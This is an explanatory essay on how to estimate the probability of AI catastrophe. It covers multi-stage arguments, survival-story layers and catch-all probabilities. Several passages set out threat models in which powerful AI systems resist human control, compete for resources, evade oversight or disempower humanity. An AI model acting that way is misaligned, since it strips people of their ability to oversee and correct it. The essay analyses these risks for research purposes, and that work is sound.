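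Yudkowsky thinks several errors combine to produce the small number. One is failing to condition on the earlier stages. Someone judging the fifth stage should imagine a world in which the first four have happened, which may be very different from the world they expect. A commenter illustrated this with a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing a blue one is 1/3, and the chance of drawing a hundred in a row is also 1/3, because the first blue bean settles the colour of the rest. Multiplying 1/3 by itself a hundred times would give almost zero. Yudkowsky says even people who know the rule tend to break it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than living through one.

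Another error is avoiding extreme probabilities, which people tend to do, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. If an event with a probability of 90% is split into 24 stages, the average stage needs a probability of about 99.6%. A cautious person who gave each stage 95% would conclude that the event had a 29% chance. The effect is milder with fewer stages and higher figures. According to a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, capping each of ten trivial conditions at 99% for the sake of humility would lower an estimate to about 90% of its proper value. A motivated sceptic can make the estimate as low as they like by adding stages.

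The last error is treating optional stages as required. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the fight never took place.

Carlsmith discussed all of this in his report. He treats his 5% as a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false. For instance, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident even if nobody found it attractive to deploy. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. Others would add far more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the report and raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44% but estimated the overall risk at 65%.

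Carlsmith also restated the argument with three premises, and then as an argument that things will be fine. All the versions gave about the same answer, though he concedes that this was a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also points out that an argument with very few premises can hide necessary conditions.

The word "fallacy" is too strong for the method itself. For any three claims:

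P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This multiplication rule is a theorem of probability and holds for any number of claims. One commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken idea that such equations are false. If the answer is too low, at least one of the probabilities was too low or the event could also happen another way, and a critic should be able to say which.

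Jeff Kaufman made a similar defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky attacked his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman said that his probabilities had all been conditional on the earlier stages, as a footnote explained, and that he knew of only one serious path to revival. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided what probability would make him sign up before he calculated his estimate. He granted that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, and took this as a reason to trust such estimates less. But businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who get through each step, and he finds that this works better than guessing the final figure directly. He argued that two examples of failure, one of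 them his own disputed estimate, were too few to condemn the method.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* observes that someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many paths to an event can make the event look very probable. Ten mutually exclusive paths at 2% each add up to 20%, but rounding each up to 5%, which still sounds modest, brings the total to 50%. People seldom write these sums down. More often they say that the case for something is disjunctive and leave the overestimate implicit, which makes it harder to catch.

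### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

A dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows both sides using these tools. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and named five things that might prevent catastrophe, giving each a probability on the assumption that the others fail:

- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Roughly the present training methods turn out to be enough to make AI safe (70%).
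- More sophisticated methods succeed where those fail (70%).
- A frightening near miss leads people to shut the technology down (60%).
- A superintelligence proves unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five routes to safety to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. This figure covers only AI systems acting against human wishes. He put other AI-related routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8%. The survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues are also routes to safety.

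Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the review contained every part of the multiple-stage fallacy. His best criticism is about the second and third items. Bentham's Bulldog supported the third partly by saying that developers can steer an AI's drives with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the behaviour people want. But the third item matters only if ordinary training of that kind has already failed, so it shouldn't rely on that training again. A reader pointed out that Harms had interpreted "present methods" too narrowly, as one form of reinforcement learning based on human ratings, and Harms accepted the correction. The correction seems to make the double counting worse, since a broader second item covers more of the techniques that the third relies on.

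Harms also objected to Bentham's Bulldog taking "the outside view" on each step, which meant relying on general uncertainty instead of the details of the case. Harms showed that the same method can produce a high estimate of risk. If someone considers each of the next hundred years separately and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each one, the chance that AI kills everyone within the century is 63%.

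On the fourth item, however, Harms did what he had accused Bentham's Bulldog of doing. For a shutdown to save humanity, he wrote, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each condition has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about a third, well below the 60% in the review. But the conditions are surely correlated, because a disaster bad enough to unite people would also make them more willing to accept a ban. The ban may also not need to be permanent, because a temporary one might buy enough time to make AI safe.

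If Bentham's Bulldog accepted the one-third figure, his estimate would rise from 2.6% to 4.4%. If the failure of present methods also made him lower the third item from 70% to 40%, it would reach 8.7%. The criticisms could more than triple his estimate and still leave it far below Soares's 90%. To get above 90% with five stages, he would need to think each had about a 98% chance of going wrong. That confidence would have to come from evidence about AI, not from arguments about method.

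### Accepting every premise and rejecting the conclusion

Advocates often find that a listener accepts each step of their argument but rejects the conclusion, and can't say which step is wrong when asked. This can be rational, even though it looks irrational.

If a listener gives each of an argument's ten premises a probability of 90%, the probability that all ten are true depends on how the premises are related. If they are either all true or all false, it is 90%. If exactly one must be false and each is equally likely to be the false one, each premise still has a probability of 90%, but the probability that all ten are true is zero. If the premises are independent, it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. In that case, the listener thinks each premise is very probably true but at least one is probably false, and has no reason to doubt any one more than the others.

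This is the situation in the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson published in 1965. An author has checked and believes every statement in her book, yet writes in the preface that it no doubt contains mistakes. She seems to contradict herself. But if the book makes 300 independent statements and she is 99% sure of each, the chance that they are all true is about 5%. She can't point to a mistake because she would have corrected any she found. The paradox arises if anyone who believes each of several claims must also believe all of them together, but a person can be confident of each claim and still doubt that they are all true.

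Such a listener should respond to replies less than an advocate might hope. If the ten premises are independent and a reply makes one of them certain, the chance that all are true rises from 35% to 39%. If the listener is instead certain that exactly one premise is false, showing that the first is true leaves the chance that all are true at zero and raises the listener's doubt about each of the others from 10% to 11.1%. Bayes' rule requires this increase from someone who has good reason to think there is a mistake somewhere, even though it looks to the advocate like moving the goalposts.

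That extreme case is artificial, though. The premises of the argument for AI catastrophe tend to support one another, since AI systems that are harder to control than people expected would also be harder to stop. If all ten premises are positively correlated, the chance that all are true is usually higher than the 35% it would be if they were independent.

This defence also has a strict limit, because the chance that at least one premise is false can't be greater than the sum of the doubts about each premise. Ten doubts of 10% add up to 100%, so the chance that all ten premises are true could be anything from 0 to 90%. But someone who is 95% sure of each of the five premises in a valid argument has doubts adding up to only 25%, and must give the conclusion at least 75%. If they give AI catastrophe only 5%, their doubts about a valid five-step argument for it must add up to at least 95%, an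 average of 19% per step. They can't claim to be nearly certain of all five steps, though they don't have to say which one is false.

### Moore's move: reasonable doubt and evasion

A listener may also reason backwards from the conclusion. The philosopher G. E. Moore did this with David Hume's principles about knowledge, which implied that Moore couldn't know that the pencil in front of him existed. Moore was more certain of the pencil than of the principles, so he concluded that at least one of the principles was false, without having to establish which. A valid argument shows only that its premises can't all be true if its conclusion is false. Whether to accept the conclusion or give up a premise depends on which is better supported.

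It is often reasonable to reject an argument before finding its flaw. Anyone shown an algebraic proof that 1 equals 2, for example, is right to reject it before finding the line that divides by zero.

Moore's reply is weaker against AI catastrophe, because nobody can see that the future is safe as Moore could see his pencil. The belief that no catastrophe will happen is itself a forecast and needs its own evidence. It has some, since past predictions of the end of the world have failed and detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong. This record is one reason many forecasters distrust multi-step arguments. Carlsmith shares the doubt, writing that his whole picture seems like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions will generally be wrong, often in ways that people discussing them had not considered. A person with this general doubt may reasonably hold a lower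 credence than the premises seem to support when taken one by one.

But they should apply the doubt only once. If it halves Carlsmith's estimate, the result is 2.6%. If it halves the probability of each of his six premises, the result is 0.08%, because the doubt has been counted six times. Someone who already allowed for the doubt when judging the premises shouldn't apply it again to the product.

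Insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere becomes evasion when the listener's credences are inconsistent, or when nothing could change them. A listener who calls every step almost certain and the conclusion absurd has to revise something. So does one who calls an objection decisive, agrees that it has failed, and then reports exactly the same credence, because that objection can't have been the main reason for the doubt.

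An advocate can find out which kind of listener they have by asking the listener how probable each premise is, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplying the answers. If the product is 40% and the listener's credence in catastrophe is 1%, the listener has to change one of the figures. If the product is 5% and the credence is about the same, the listener has already explained the disagreement, and the advocate has no grounds for insisting that the listener name a false premise.

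## Refuting a whole list, and the objections nobody has listed

Ruling out one route to safety usually raises credence in catastrophe by only a few percentage points, because most of that route's probability shifts to the other routes. Ruling out a whole list of routes can raise it much more, depending on how much probability a person had assigned to routes not on the list.

### The elimination rule

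Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a credence of H, and gives a list of routes to safety a total of S. The routes must be exclusive, so that no future counts under two of them. The person then becomes convinced that every route on the list is closed. By the definition of conditional probability:

new credence = P(catastrophe and every listed route closed) ÷ P(every listed route closed)

If a catastrophe happens, humanity has taken none of the routes, so the first of these probabilities is simply H. The other is 1 − S. The elimination rule is therefore:

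new credence = H / (1 − S)

The remaining probability belongs to the catch-all, which covers every route to safety that nobody has listed. Its size matters a lot. Ruth and Tom both have a credence of 5% in AI catastrophe, but Tom thinks the list covers nearly every way things could go well and Ruth doesn't.

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 5% | 5% |
| Listed routes to safety | 60% | 90% |
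| Catch-all | 35% | 5% |
| Catastrophe, if every listed route closes | 12.5% | 50% |

Ruth ends at 5/40 (12.5%) and Tom at 5/10 (50%). Both started with a credence of 5%, heard the same replies and accepted all of them, and neither made a mistake. An advocate who knew only their starting credence could not have predicted the difference.

Once every listed objection has been refuted, the probability of catastrophe depends only on the ratio between its probability and the catch-all's. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a philosophy paper about the same kind of reasoning in science, describes the resulting ceiling. However many rival theories scientists eliminate, the probability of the surviving theory can't exceed its original probability divided by the sum of that probability and the catch-all's, unless they also find evidence against the catch-all. Ruth's ceiling is 12.5%,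 and replies about the listed routes can't raise her credence above it.

The order of the replies affects how impressive each one looks. If Tom's 90% consists of three routes at 30% each, closing them in turn raises his credence in catastrophe from 5% to 7.1%, then to 12.5%, then to 50%. Whichever route is closed last will seem to account for nearly all of the increase.

Applying the rule also means counting routes rather than objections. If ten objections are all reasons to think AI progress will stall, refuting all ten deals with at most one route.

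### Replies that only weaken a route

The rule assumes that each route closes completely, and few replies achieve that. Suppose instead that the replies contain evidence that is half as probable in a future that takes one of the listed routes as in any other future. The weight of each listed route then halves relative to everything else. Ruth's 60% counts as 30%, and her new credence is:

5 / (5 + 30 + 35) = 7.1%

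Tom's 90% counts as 45%, which raises his credence to 5/55, or 9.1%. That is a gain of four percentage points, compared with 45 from complete refutations. Even replies that cut every listed route to a tenth of its weight would raise him only to 26.3%. The same replies would bring Ruth to 10.9%, most of the way to her ceiling. People like Tom, whose credence would rise most after a complete refutation, also miss out on the largest part of that rise when the refutation is slightly incomplete.

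### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to argue for AI risk by going through the routes to safety. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails. They describe two ways for each to fail, and raise a challenge to all four:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. The challenge is that AI may help to improve AI, and that progress has followed predictably from investment in computing power. Nor does the threat require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and of weapons might be enough.
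- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. The challenge is that people don't agree about the danger, the technology is very tempting, and each competitor has reason to continue if the others might. An accident could change this, but small accidents are unlikely to bring about a ban and very large ones are unlikely to happen.
- **Alignment.** Powerful systems exist, but destroying humanity would not serve their goals. They wouldn't need to be benevolent, only indifferent. The challenge is that they would still compete with people for resources and resist human control. If some systems did turn out to be indifferent and simply left the Earth, developers would go back to work on systems that were more useful to them.
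- **Oversight.** Some systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. The challenge is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up.

The last challenge depends heavily on the paper's time frame of "a few thousand years". If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, independently of other years, the chance of failure is about 3% over thirty years, but 63% over a thousand and 95% over three thousand. The authors use the long time frame against other stories too. They grant that a shortage of training data might slow AI down, but say this matters more over the next few decades than over the next few millennia. They also point out that no ban prompted by an accident has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years.

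It therefore matters what period a reader's credence covers. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 5% can accept that a ban would not last three thousand years and still expect one to last eighty, so a ban could still be a way to avoid the catastrophe they have in mind.

The probability of catastrophe also depends on what counts as survival. Cappelen and colleagues say humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a world in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives as a failure. Anyone who regards a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe has to move such futures out of the alignment story and assign catastrophe a higher probability.

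### From four stories to a probability

The paper treats the stories as layers of protection, and compares them to four biased coins. Humanity tosses the first coin and survives if it lands heads. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on. Only four tails in a row mean destruction. Writing T, C, A and O for the success of the four layers in the order above:

P(destruction) = P(not T) × P(not C given not T) × P(not A given not T and not C) × P(not O given that the other three fail)

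Conditioning each layer on the failure of the earlier ones makes the routes exclusive, so a world with both a scientific barrier and a ban counts only once. The authors worked out the result for five imaginary people:

| Chance that the layer works if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
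| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they never differ by more than a factor of nine about whether a layer will work. (The paper attaches the 6,561 to the chance of survival, which differs by less than a factor of three.)

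Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's figures are inappropriate given the challenges, and that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. They argue that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, one must then give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of preventing it. The arithmetic is right, but whether 75% is too high depends on how strong the challenges to alignment and oversight are.

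Replies that merely weaken the layers can have a large effect in this model. If they persuaded the moderate optimist to lower each layer's chance of working from 50% to 25%, the estimate of catastrophe would rise from 6.25% to 31.6%. Halving the weight of each route, as in the example of Ruth and Tom, would raise it only to 11.8%. The estimates differ because each layer backs up the ones before it. Any probability the plateaus lose passes to alignment and oversight, which have also become less reliable, so more of it reaches catastrophe. It also takes stronger evidence to lower a layer from 50% to 25% than to halve a route's weight, since the odds that the layer works fall from 1:1 to 1:3. An advocate who says that a reply "halves" an optimist's hopes should specify whether it halves each layer's chance of working or each route's weight.

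### Whether the challenges close a route

Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the challenges to the alignment story do little to weaken it. The paper says that each story faces "significant challenges" but never defines the term. Svarc suggests that a challenge is significant only if it makes it unreasonable to give the story a probability of 90% or more, and he thinks none of the challenges to alignment does this.

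Svarc's main comparison is with nation-states. They pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but these facts alone don't show that states will destroy humanity. An argument for that conclusion would need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. Similarly, an AI system may want some power without being willing to sacrifice everything else for it. Svarc observes that a father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest.

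Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that states deter one another because their strength is comparable, and people might have no way to deter a superintelligence. They added that over thousands of years nation-states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe too. But they also said that their challenges were meant only to lower the probability that alignment succeeds, not to prove that it will fail. Lowering it by a few percentage points, they said, was enough for the argument about power-seeking.

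This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it limits what a reader can conclude from it. The challenges weaken the four stories without ruling any of them out. A reader who applied the elimination rule as if all four were impossible would go far beyond the paper's claims.

### Upper and lower bounds

The four-layer model has no catch-all. It treats humanity as destroyed if all four stories fail. Ruth gives catastrophe only 5%, but if she put her 60% for the listed routes into the model, she would get a 40% chance of destruction, because the model would count her 35% for unlisted routes as destruction too.

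The philosopher Leonard Dung makes this criticism in a commentary on the paper. If the paper omits any way of surviving, its method overestimates the risk, so its result is an upper bound. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them hostile to human goals and none under human supervision. The systems keep one another from taking over. Humanity survives in this world even though there is no plateau, the systems aren't aligned, and people can't detect and disable them. Dung suggests a similar explanation for why no individual human has yet destroyed humanity: no one person has the power, and large groups who want to do it would find it hard to organise.

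In the original paper, Cappelen and colleagues had counted such worlds as a limiting case of oversight. They also put rescue by God or aliens, and even heaven and hell, under oversight. Dung replies that even if a category logically includes a scenario, the estimate of the category's probability will be too low if nobody thought about that scenario when making it. He thinks adding a fifth story that means "any other way of surviving" doesn't help either, because nobody can judge the probability of a collection of scenarios without some idea of what is in it.

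His remedy is to combine the method with its opposite, the traditional approach of describing ways AI could destroy humanity. The traditional approach underestimates the risk if it misses any, so it gives a lower bound. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% is an example. A more recent one comes from *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, a project of the 2026 AI Safety Camp. It divides doom into mutually exclusive branches and estimates how likely each is to happen and, if it does, how likely it is to end in doom. Using both approaches gives a range. It also helps catch mistakes, because if the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

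Dung's proposal is sound, but its figures are bounds only if the sole error is leaving possibilities out. A person who overestimates each destruction story can get a "lower bound" far above the true risk, and one who is too hopeful about alignment can get an "upper bound" far below it. The two estimates must also cover the same outcome over the same period. Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% therefore can't serve as the two ends of a range. Carlsmith's estimate covers the years to 2070 and counts a permanent loss of power as a failure, while the other covers a few thousand years and does not always count it.

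In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accepted the world of many rival AI systems as a fifth survival story. They agreed "in principle" that their model gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. They compared it to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate the chance of each. There may be reasons you haven't thought of, so your estimate of the chance he comes is an upper bound. But you understand quite well why people miss parties, and it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason you hadn't listed.

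A small catch-all is justified for party guests because people have seen guests miss parties many times, and hosts would have noticed if unlisted reasons accounted for half of all absences. It is hard to justify one for AI because nobody has watched even one civilisation develop superintelligence, so there is no record of how often civilisations survive for unexpected reasons. The exchange also gives a little evidence that the list was incomplete, since a critic's suggestion added a fifth story to it.

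Kate Vredenburgh writes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that debates about AI usually start by assuming humanity will survive and then ask what could go wrong, whereas the survival-story method starts by assuming powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asks what could save it. Futures nobody has listed therefore count as survival under the first assumption and as destruction under the second. Cappelen and colleagues see the change as an advantage because it makes sceptics explain how humanity will survive. The exercise is useful, but a sceptic who fails to name a route to survival need not assign all the remaining probability to destruction.

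### Layers that fail together

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) gives a reason to raise the estimate. The moderate optimist gives each layer an even chance because they have no reason to favour success or failure. Grossi argues that they do have a reason to favour failure, because some ways of overseeing AI systems rely on other AI systems, and those methods fail if alignment has failed.

Suppose that oversight could work in two ways, with the help of aligned AI or without it, and that a person has no idea which is more likely. Half of the 50% for oversight then depends on alignment. If alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing:

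0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on powerful AI, which is a crude way of preventing dangerous systems from doing harm. If the cultural plateau has failed, this method is gone as well. Only one kind in three is left, so the chance that oversight works falls to a third of 50%, or 16.7%, and the chance of destruction becomes:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.833 = 10.4%

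The paper describes the change from 6.25% to 9.4% as roughly a 33% increase, but it is a 50% increase. The change to 10.4% is a 67% increase.

The four-layer formula is still correct, because it already uses the probability that oversight works given that the other layers have failed. Someone who estimates that probability carefully will have allowed for the dependence. Grossi's warning is for people who write down 50% because they don't know. Such numbers are arbitrary, including his own, because they depend on how many kinds of oversight one distinguishes. With two kinds that need no help from AI and one that does, the chance of destruction would be 8.3%. These calculations assume that a person without evidence should treat the possibilities as equally probable, a principle Grossi admits is controversial.

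Dependence also matters to the elimination rule, which assumes that closing one route doesn't affect the others. Grossi describes a case where it does. After an alarming accident, governments try to ban AI research, and funding dries up. The ban fails, and a powerful system emerges anyway, mainly by improving itself. Because researchers stopped studying such systems, their methods of control are out of date. Learning that the ban has failed should therefore also lower one's confidence in oversight, and raise one's credence in catastrophe by more than the rule implies.

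### Putting a number on the catch-all

Grossi's other argument pushes the estimate down, possibly by a great deal. Suppose the moderate optimist adds a catch-all as a fifth layer and, knowing nothing about it, gives it a 50% chance of saving humanity if the other four fail. The chance of destruction halves from 6.25% to 3.1%. Now suppose this person learns that the catch-all contains four separate survival stories, and gives each of them 50%. The result is:

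0.0625 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.39%

The estimate has fallen by a factor of sixteen, and nobody knows whether there are four unlisted stories, forty, or none. Grossi thinks history is little help, because people have often failed to foresee what a technology would do. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first refused to seek a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly give the catch-all a number or even a range, and that the same is probably true of the chance of destruction. One can only state what that chance would be for a given value of the catch-all.

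The philosopher Abner Shimony reached a similar view about scientific theories in 1970. He wanted scientists to stay open to theories nobody had yet proposed, so he included a catch-all hypothesis to cover them, but suggested giving it no numerical weight. In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) formalized this idea by giving the catch-all an unspecified probability greater than zero. The absolute probabilities of the listed hypotheses are then unknown, but their ratios are still known.

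They illustrate the point with a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive, which is 3.2 million times as probable if the kitchen is careless as if it is careful. If those were the only two hypotheses, she could be practically certain of carelessness. Instead she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated. Her evidence all but rules out one hypothesis, but it doesn't establish the other, because five positive results are very improbable under both.

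Replies to objections can have the same limited effect. Strong evidence that AI progress won't stall makes catastrophe more probable relative to a technical plateau, but it doesn't settle how probable catastrophe is relative to ways of avoiding it that nobody has described.

One response is to make no claim about the unlisted routes. The statistician Dennis Lindley did this in a discussion reproduced by *G.A. Barnard* (2015), saying that probabilities of this kind hold only among the hypotheses people have suggested, on the condition that there is nothing new. If somebody thinks of a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". This position is coherent for a statistician comparing models, but it doesn't help a person who has to decide how worried to be, because the danger doesn't depend on which futures people have suggested.

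Grossi's conclusion is also too strong for this purpose. Anyone who has a credence in AI catastrophe, and knows how much of the remaining probability they assign to particular routes to avoiding it, has already given the catch-all a probability by subtraction. That probability may be poorly supported, but some such estimates are better supported than others. The fall to 0.39% requires four unlisted stories that each have an even chance of working after everything else has failed, independently of one another. Those assumptions are very optimistic, and ignorance alone doesn't support them.

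A person's credence in catastrophe should include catastrophes that nobody has described, just as the catch-all includes undescribed ways of avoiding catastrophe. A sceptic who enlarges the catch-all because technology is unpredictable has to consider raising the credence in catastrophe for the same reason. If both grow in the same proportion, the elimination rule's ceiling does not change.

When somebody names a new route to safety, its probability should normally come out of the catch-all. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off". If Ruth reads Dung's commentary and decides that rivalry between AI systems has a 10% chance of being what saves humanity, her catch-all can fall from 35% to 25% and her credence in catastrophe can stay at 5%. She had already allowed for something of the kind. Tom's catch-all holds only 5%, so he can't do this. He has to take probability from catastrophe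 or from the listed routes, and admit that he overestimated how complete the list was.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists can't be trusted to know when they have listed every plausible fundamental theory about a remote part of nature. They often support such a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the list includes every plausible rival. Stanford accepts that elimination usually works in everyday life, where people can think of the relevant possibilities. But his 2006 book describes cases in which scientists became confident in a theory this way, and others later came to prefer a theory that the first group had never thought of. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Wenmackers and Romeijn mention that the physicist Pierre Duhem expressed the same worry about light in 1906. People had argued over whether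 light consisted of particles or waves, and Duhem asked whether it might be something else altogether, as quantum theory later showed it was.

If there is probably at least one unknown theory as plausible as the best known one, the catch-all should be about as probable as the best known theory. That theory's probability then can't rise above about 50%, however thoroughly scientists refute the others on the list. Tom's case has the same structure, and he also ends at 50%.

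*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that Stanford claims more than his history shows, because people's failure to notice alternatives that exist doesn't mean that there are alternatives in any given case. The paper does accept that a list that feels complete can still be flawed, either because it leaves something out or because it covers everything only by including an entry too general for anyone to evaluate.

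Its example of the over-general entry comes from the study of human origins. Researchers once argued over whether modern humans evolved in Africa and then spread, or evolved in several regions at once. "In Africa only, elsewhere only, both, or neither" covers every case. But as genetic evidence accumulated, researchers began debating how much different ancient populations had interbred, and the list didn't help answer that. An oversight story broad enough to include rival AI systems, visiting aliens and heaven has the same defect. It makes the list complete, but nobody can judge its probability, and a reply to the ordinary version of oversight addresses only part of it.

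The scientists in Stanford's historical cases were looking for the one true explanation of something that had already happened. With AI, people can deliberately create some routes to safety, and they have strong reasons to look for new ones as danger approaches. This probably makes unlisted routes to safety more important for AI than the historical cases alone would suggest. But the same creativity could open unlisted routes to catastrophe, since some people will use AI to do harm.

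### When a list is complete enough

Under the elimination rule, refuting every objection on a list raises a person's credence in catastrophe from H to H/(1 − S), where S is the credence they gave to the listed objections. Their credence in catastrophe at least doubles only if S was at least 50%, whatever H was. It reaches 50% or more only if H was at least as large as their catch-all, the credence they gave to objections not on the list.

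The second threshold is very demanding for sceptics. Someone who gives catastrophe 20% reaches even odds if they had given the listed objections 60% before hearing them refuted. Someone at 5% must have given them 90%, and someone at 1% must have given them 98%. An incomplete list will also move a more sceptical listener less.

A person who claims to have a list that complete should be able to say why. One good reason is long experience of similar cases, which lets a mechanic conclude that a fuse has blown after ruling out the other usual faults. Another would be a long and serious search by people who wanted to find more routes, although how much a failed search shows is a separate question. According to *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, evidence that scientists have run out of plausible alternatives might include funding for people outside the mainstream, along with long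 stability in a field despite vigorous efforts to think of new theories. The study of AI catastrophe is young and its subject changes every few months, so it can't yet offer much evidence of that kind.

The list must also match the listener's own reasons for optimism. A published list contains the routes to survival that its author finds worth discussing, but the listener may be relying mostly on different ones. *AI Survival Stories* does better than most lists because it sorts futures by what would have to happen in them, rather than just collecting critics' objections. Its four stories probably cover most of what a typical optimist has in mind.

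A reader might give catastrophe 5%, the four survival stories 75% and everything else 20%, using the paper's time frame and definition of survival. If the paper had ruled out all four stories, her credence in catastrophe should rise to 20%. If its challenges halve the weight of each story, which is generous to some of the challenges, it should rise to 8%. To take her past 20%, an advocate would have to give her a reason to think there are few other ways to survive, or new evidence that catastrophe is likely.

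## When the failure of objections is itself evidence

If able people have searched hard for a sound objection to the argument for AI catastrophe and found none, their failure is some evidence that none exists. This evidence is separate from what the individual replies show, so it can raise credence in catastrophe even if each reply only undercuts its objection. Its strength depends on how likely the searchers were to find a sound objection if there was one, and on who chose the objections.

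### The No Alternatives Argument

Philosophers of physics have studied this kind of reasoning because physicists sometimes trust a theory long before they can test it. In a post for Oxford University Press's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger give the Higgs particle as an example. Physicists were fairly sure from the mid-1980s that it existed, because no other theory seemed able to make particle physics consistent, and experimenters at CERN eventually found it. Defenders of string theory, which experiments have not confirmed, also point to the lack of a comparable rival.

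*The No Alternatives Argument* (2014), by the same three philosophers, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. A theory has some unknown number of alternatives. An alternative must fit the existing data, meet the same theoretical constraints and make different predictions about future experiments.
2. Scientists have searched for an alternative for a long time and found none.
3. Their failure is more probable if there are few alternatives than if there are many, so it is evidence that there are few.
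4. Scientists have no perfectly reliable way of picking the right theory from those that fit the data. The fewer alternatives there are, the more probable it is that the theory they have is right.
5. The failure to find an alternative therefore makes the theory more probable.

The failure might also have another cause. Alternatives may exist that scientists haven't found because the problem is too hard for them. The proof includes this as a separate variable, the difficulty of the problem, and it needs five conditions:

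- For someone who already knows how many alternatives there are, the failure to find one carries no further information about the theory.
- The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty.
- More alternatives never make failure more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
- More alternatives never make the theory more probable.
- The reasoner is unsure how many alternatives there are. For at least two of the numbers they consider possible, the larger one makes both the failure and the theory less probable.

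If all five hold, the failure must raise the theory's probability, even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it. But the theorem gives no minimum for the increase, and Dawid and colleagues point out that the failure may confirm that the problem is hard more than it confirms the theory.

### Sound objections in place of alternative theories

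The same reasoning works for objections. Call an objection decisive if it would leave a well-informed reader with a very low credence in AI catastrophe. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that a decisive objection exists, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If one exists, her credence in catastrophe should be 2%, and if none does, it should be 20%. Her current credence is the average of the two, 11%.

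Critics then search for a decisive objection and find none. If none exists, they were certain to fail. If one exists, she thinks they had a 20% chance of missing it if such objections are easy to find and a 90% chance if they are hard to find. She considers these equally likely, so the overall chance of missing it is 55%. Her probability that no decisive objection exists becomes:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 64.5%

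Her credence in catastrophe rises from 11% to 13.6%. It would have risen to 17% if she had been sure decisive objections are easy to find, and to only 11.5% if she had been sure they are hard to find. No number of failed searches can take her above 20%, because that would be her credence even if she were certain the argument had no decisive flaw.

Some of the five conditions easily apply to AI risk. The more sound objections there are, the harder it is for a serious search to miss them all. A larger number of sound objections also makes catastrophe less probable, although one decisive objection outweighs ten minor ones. And most people are unsure whether a decisive objection exists.

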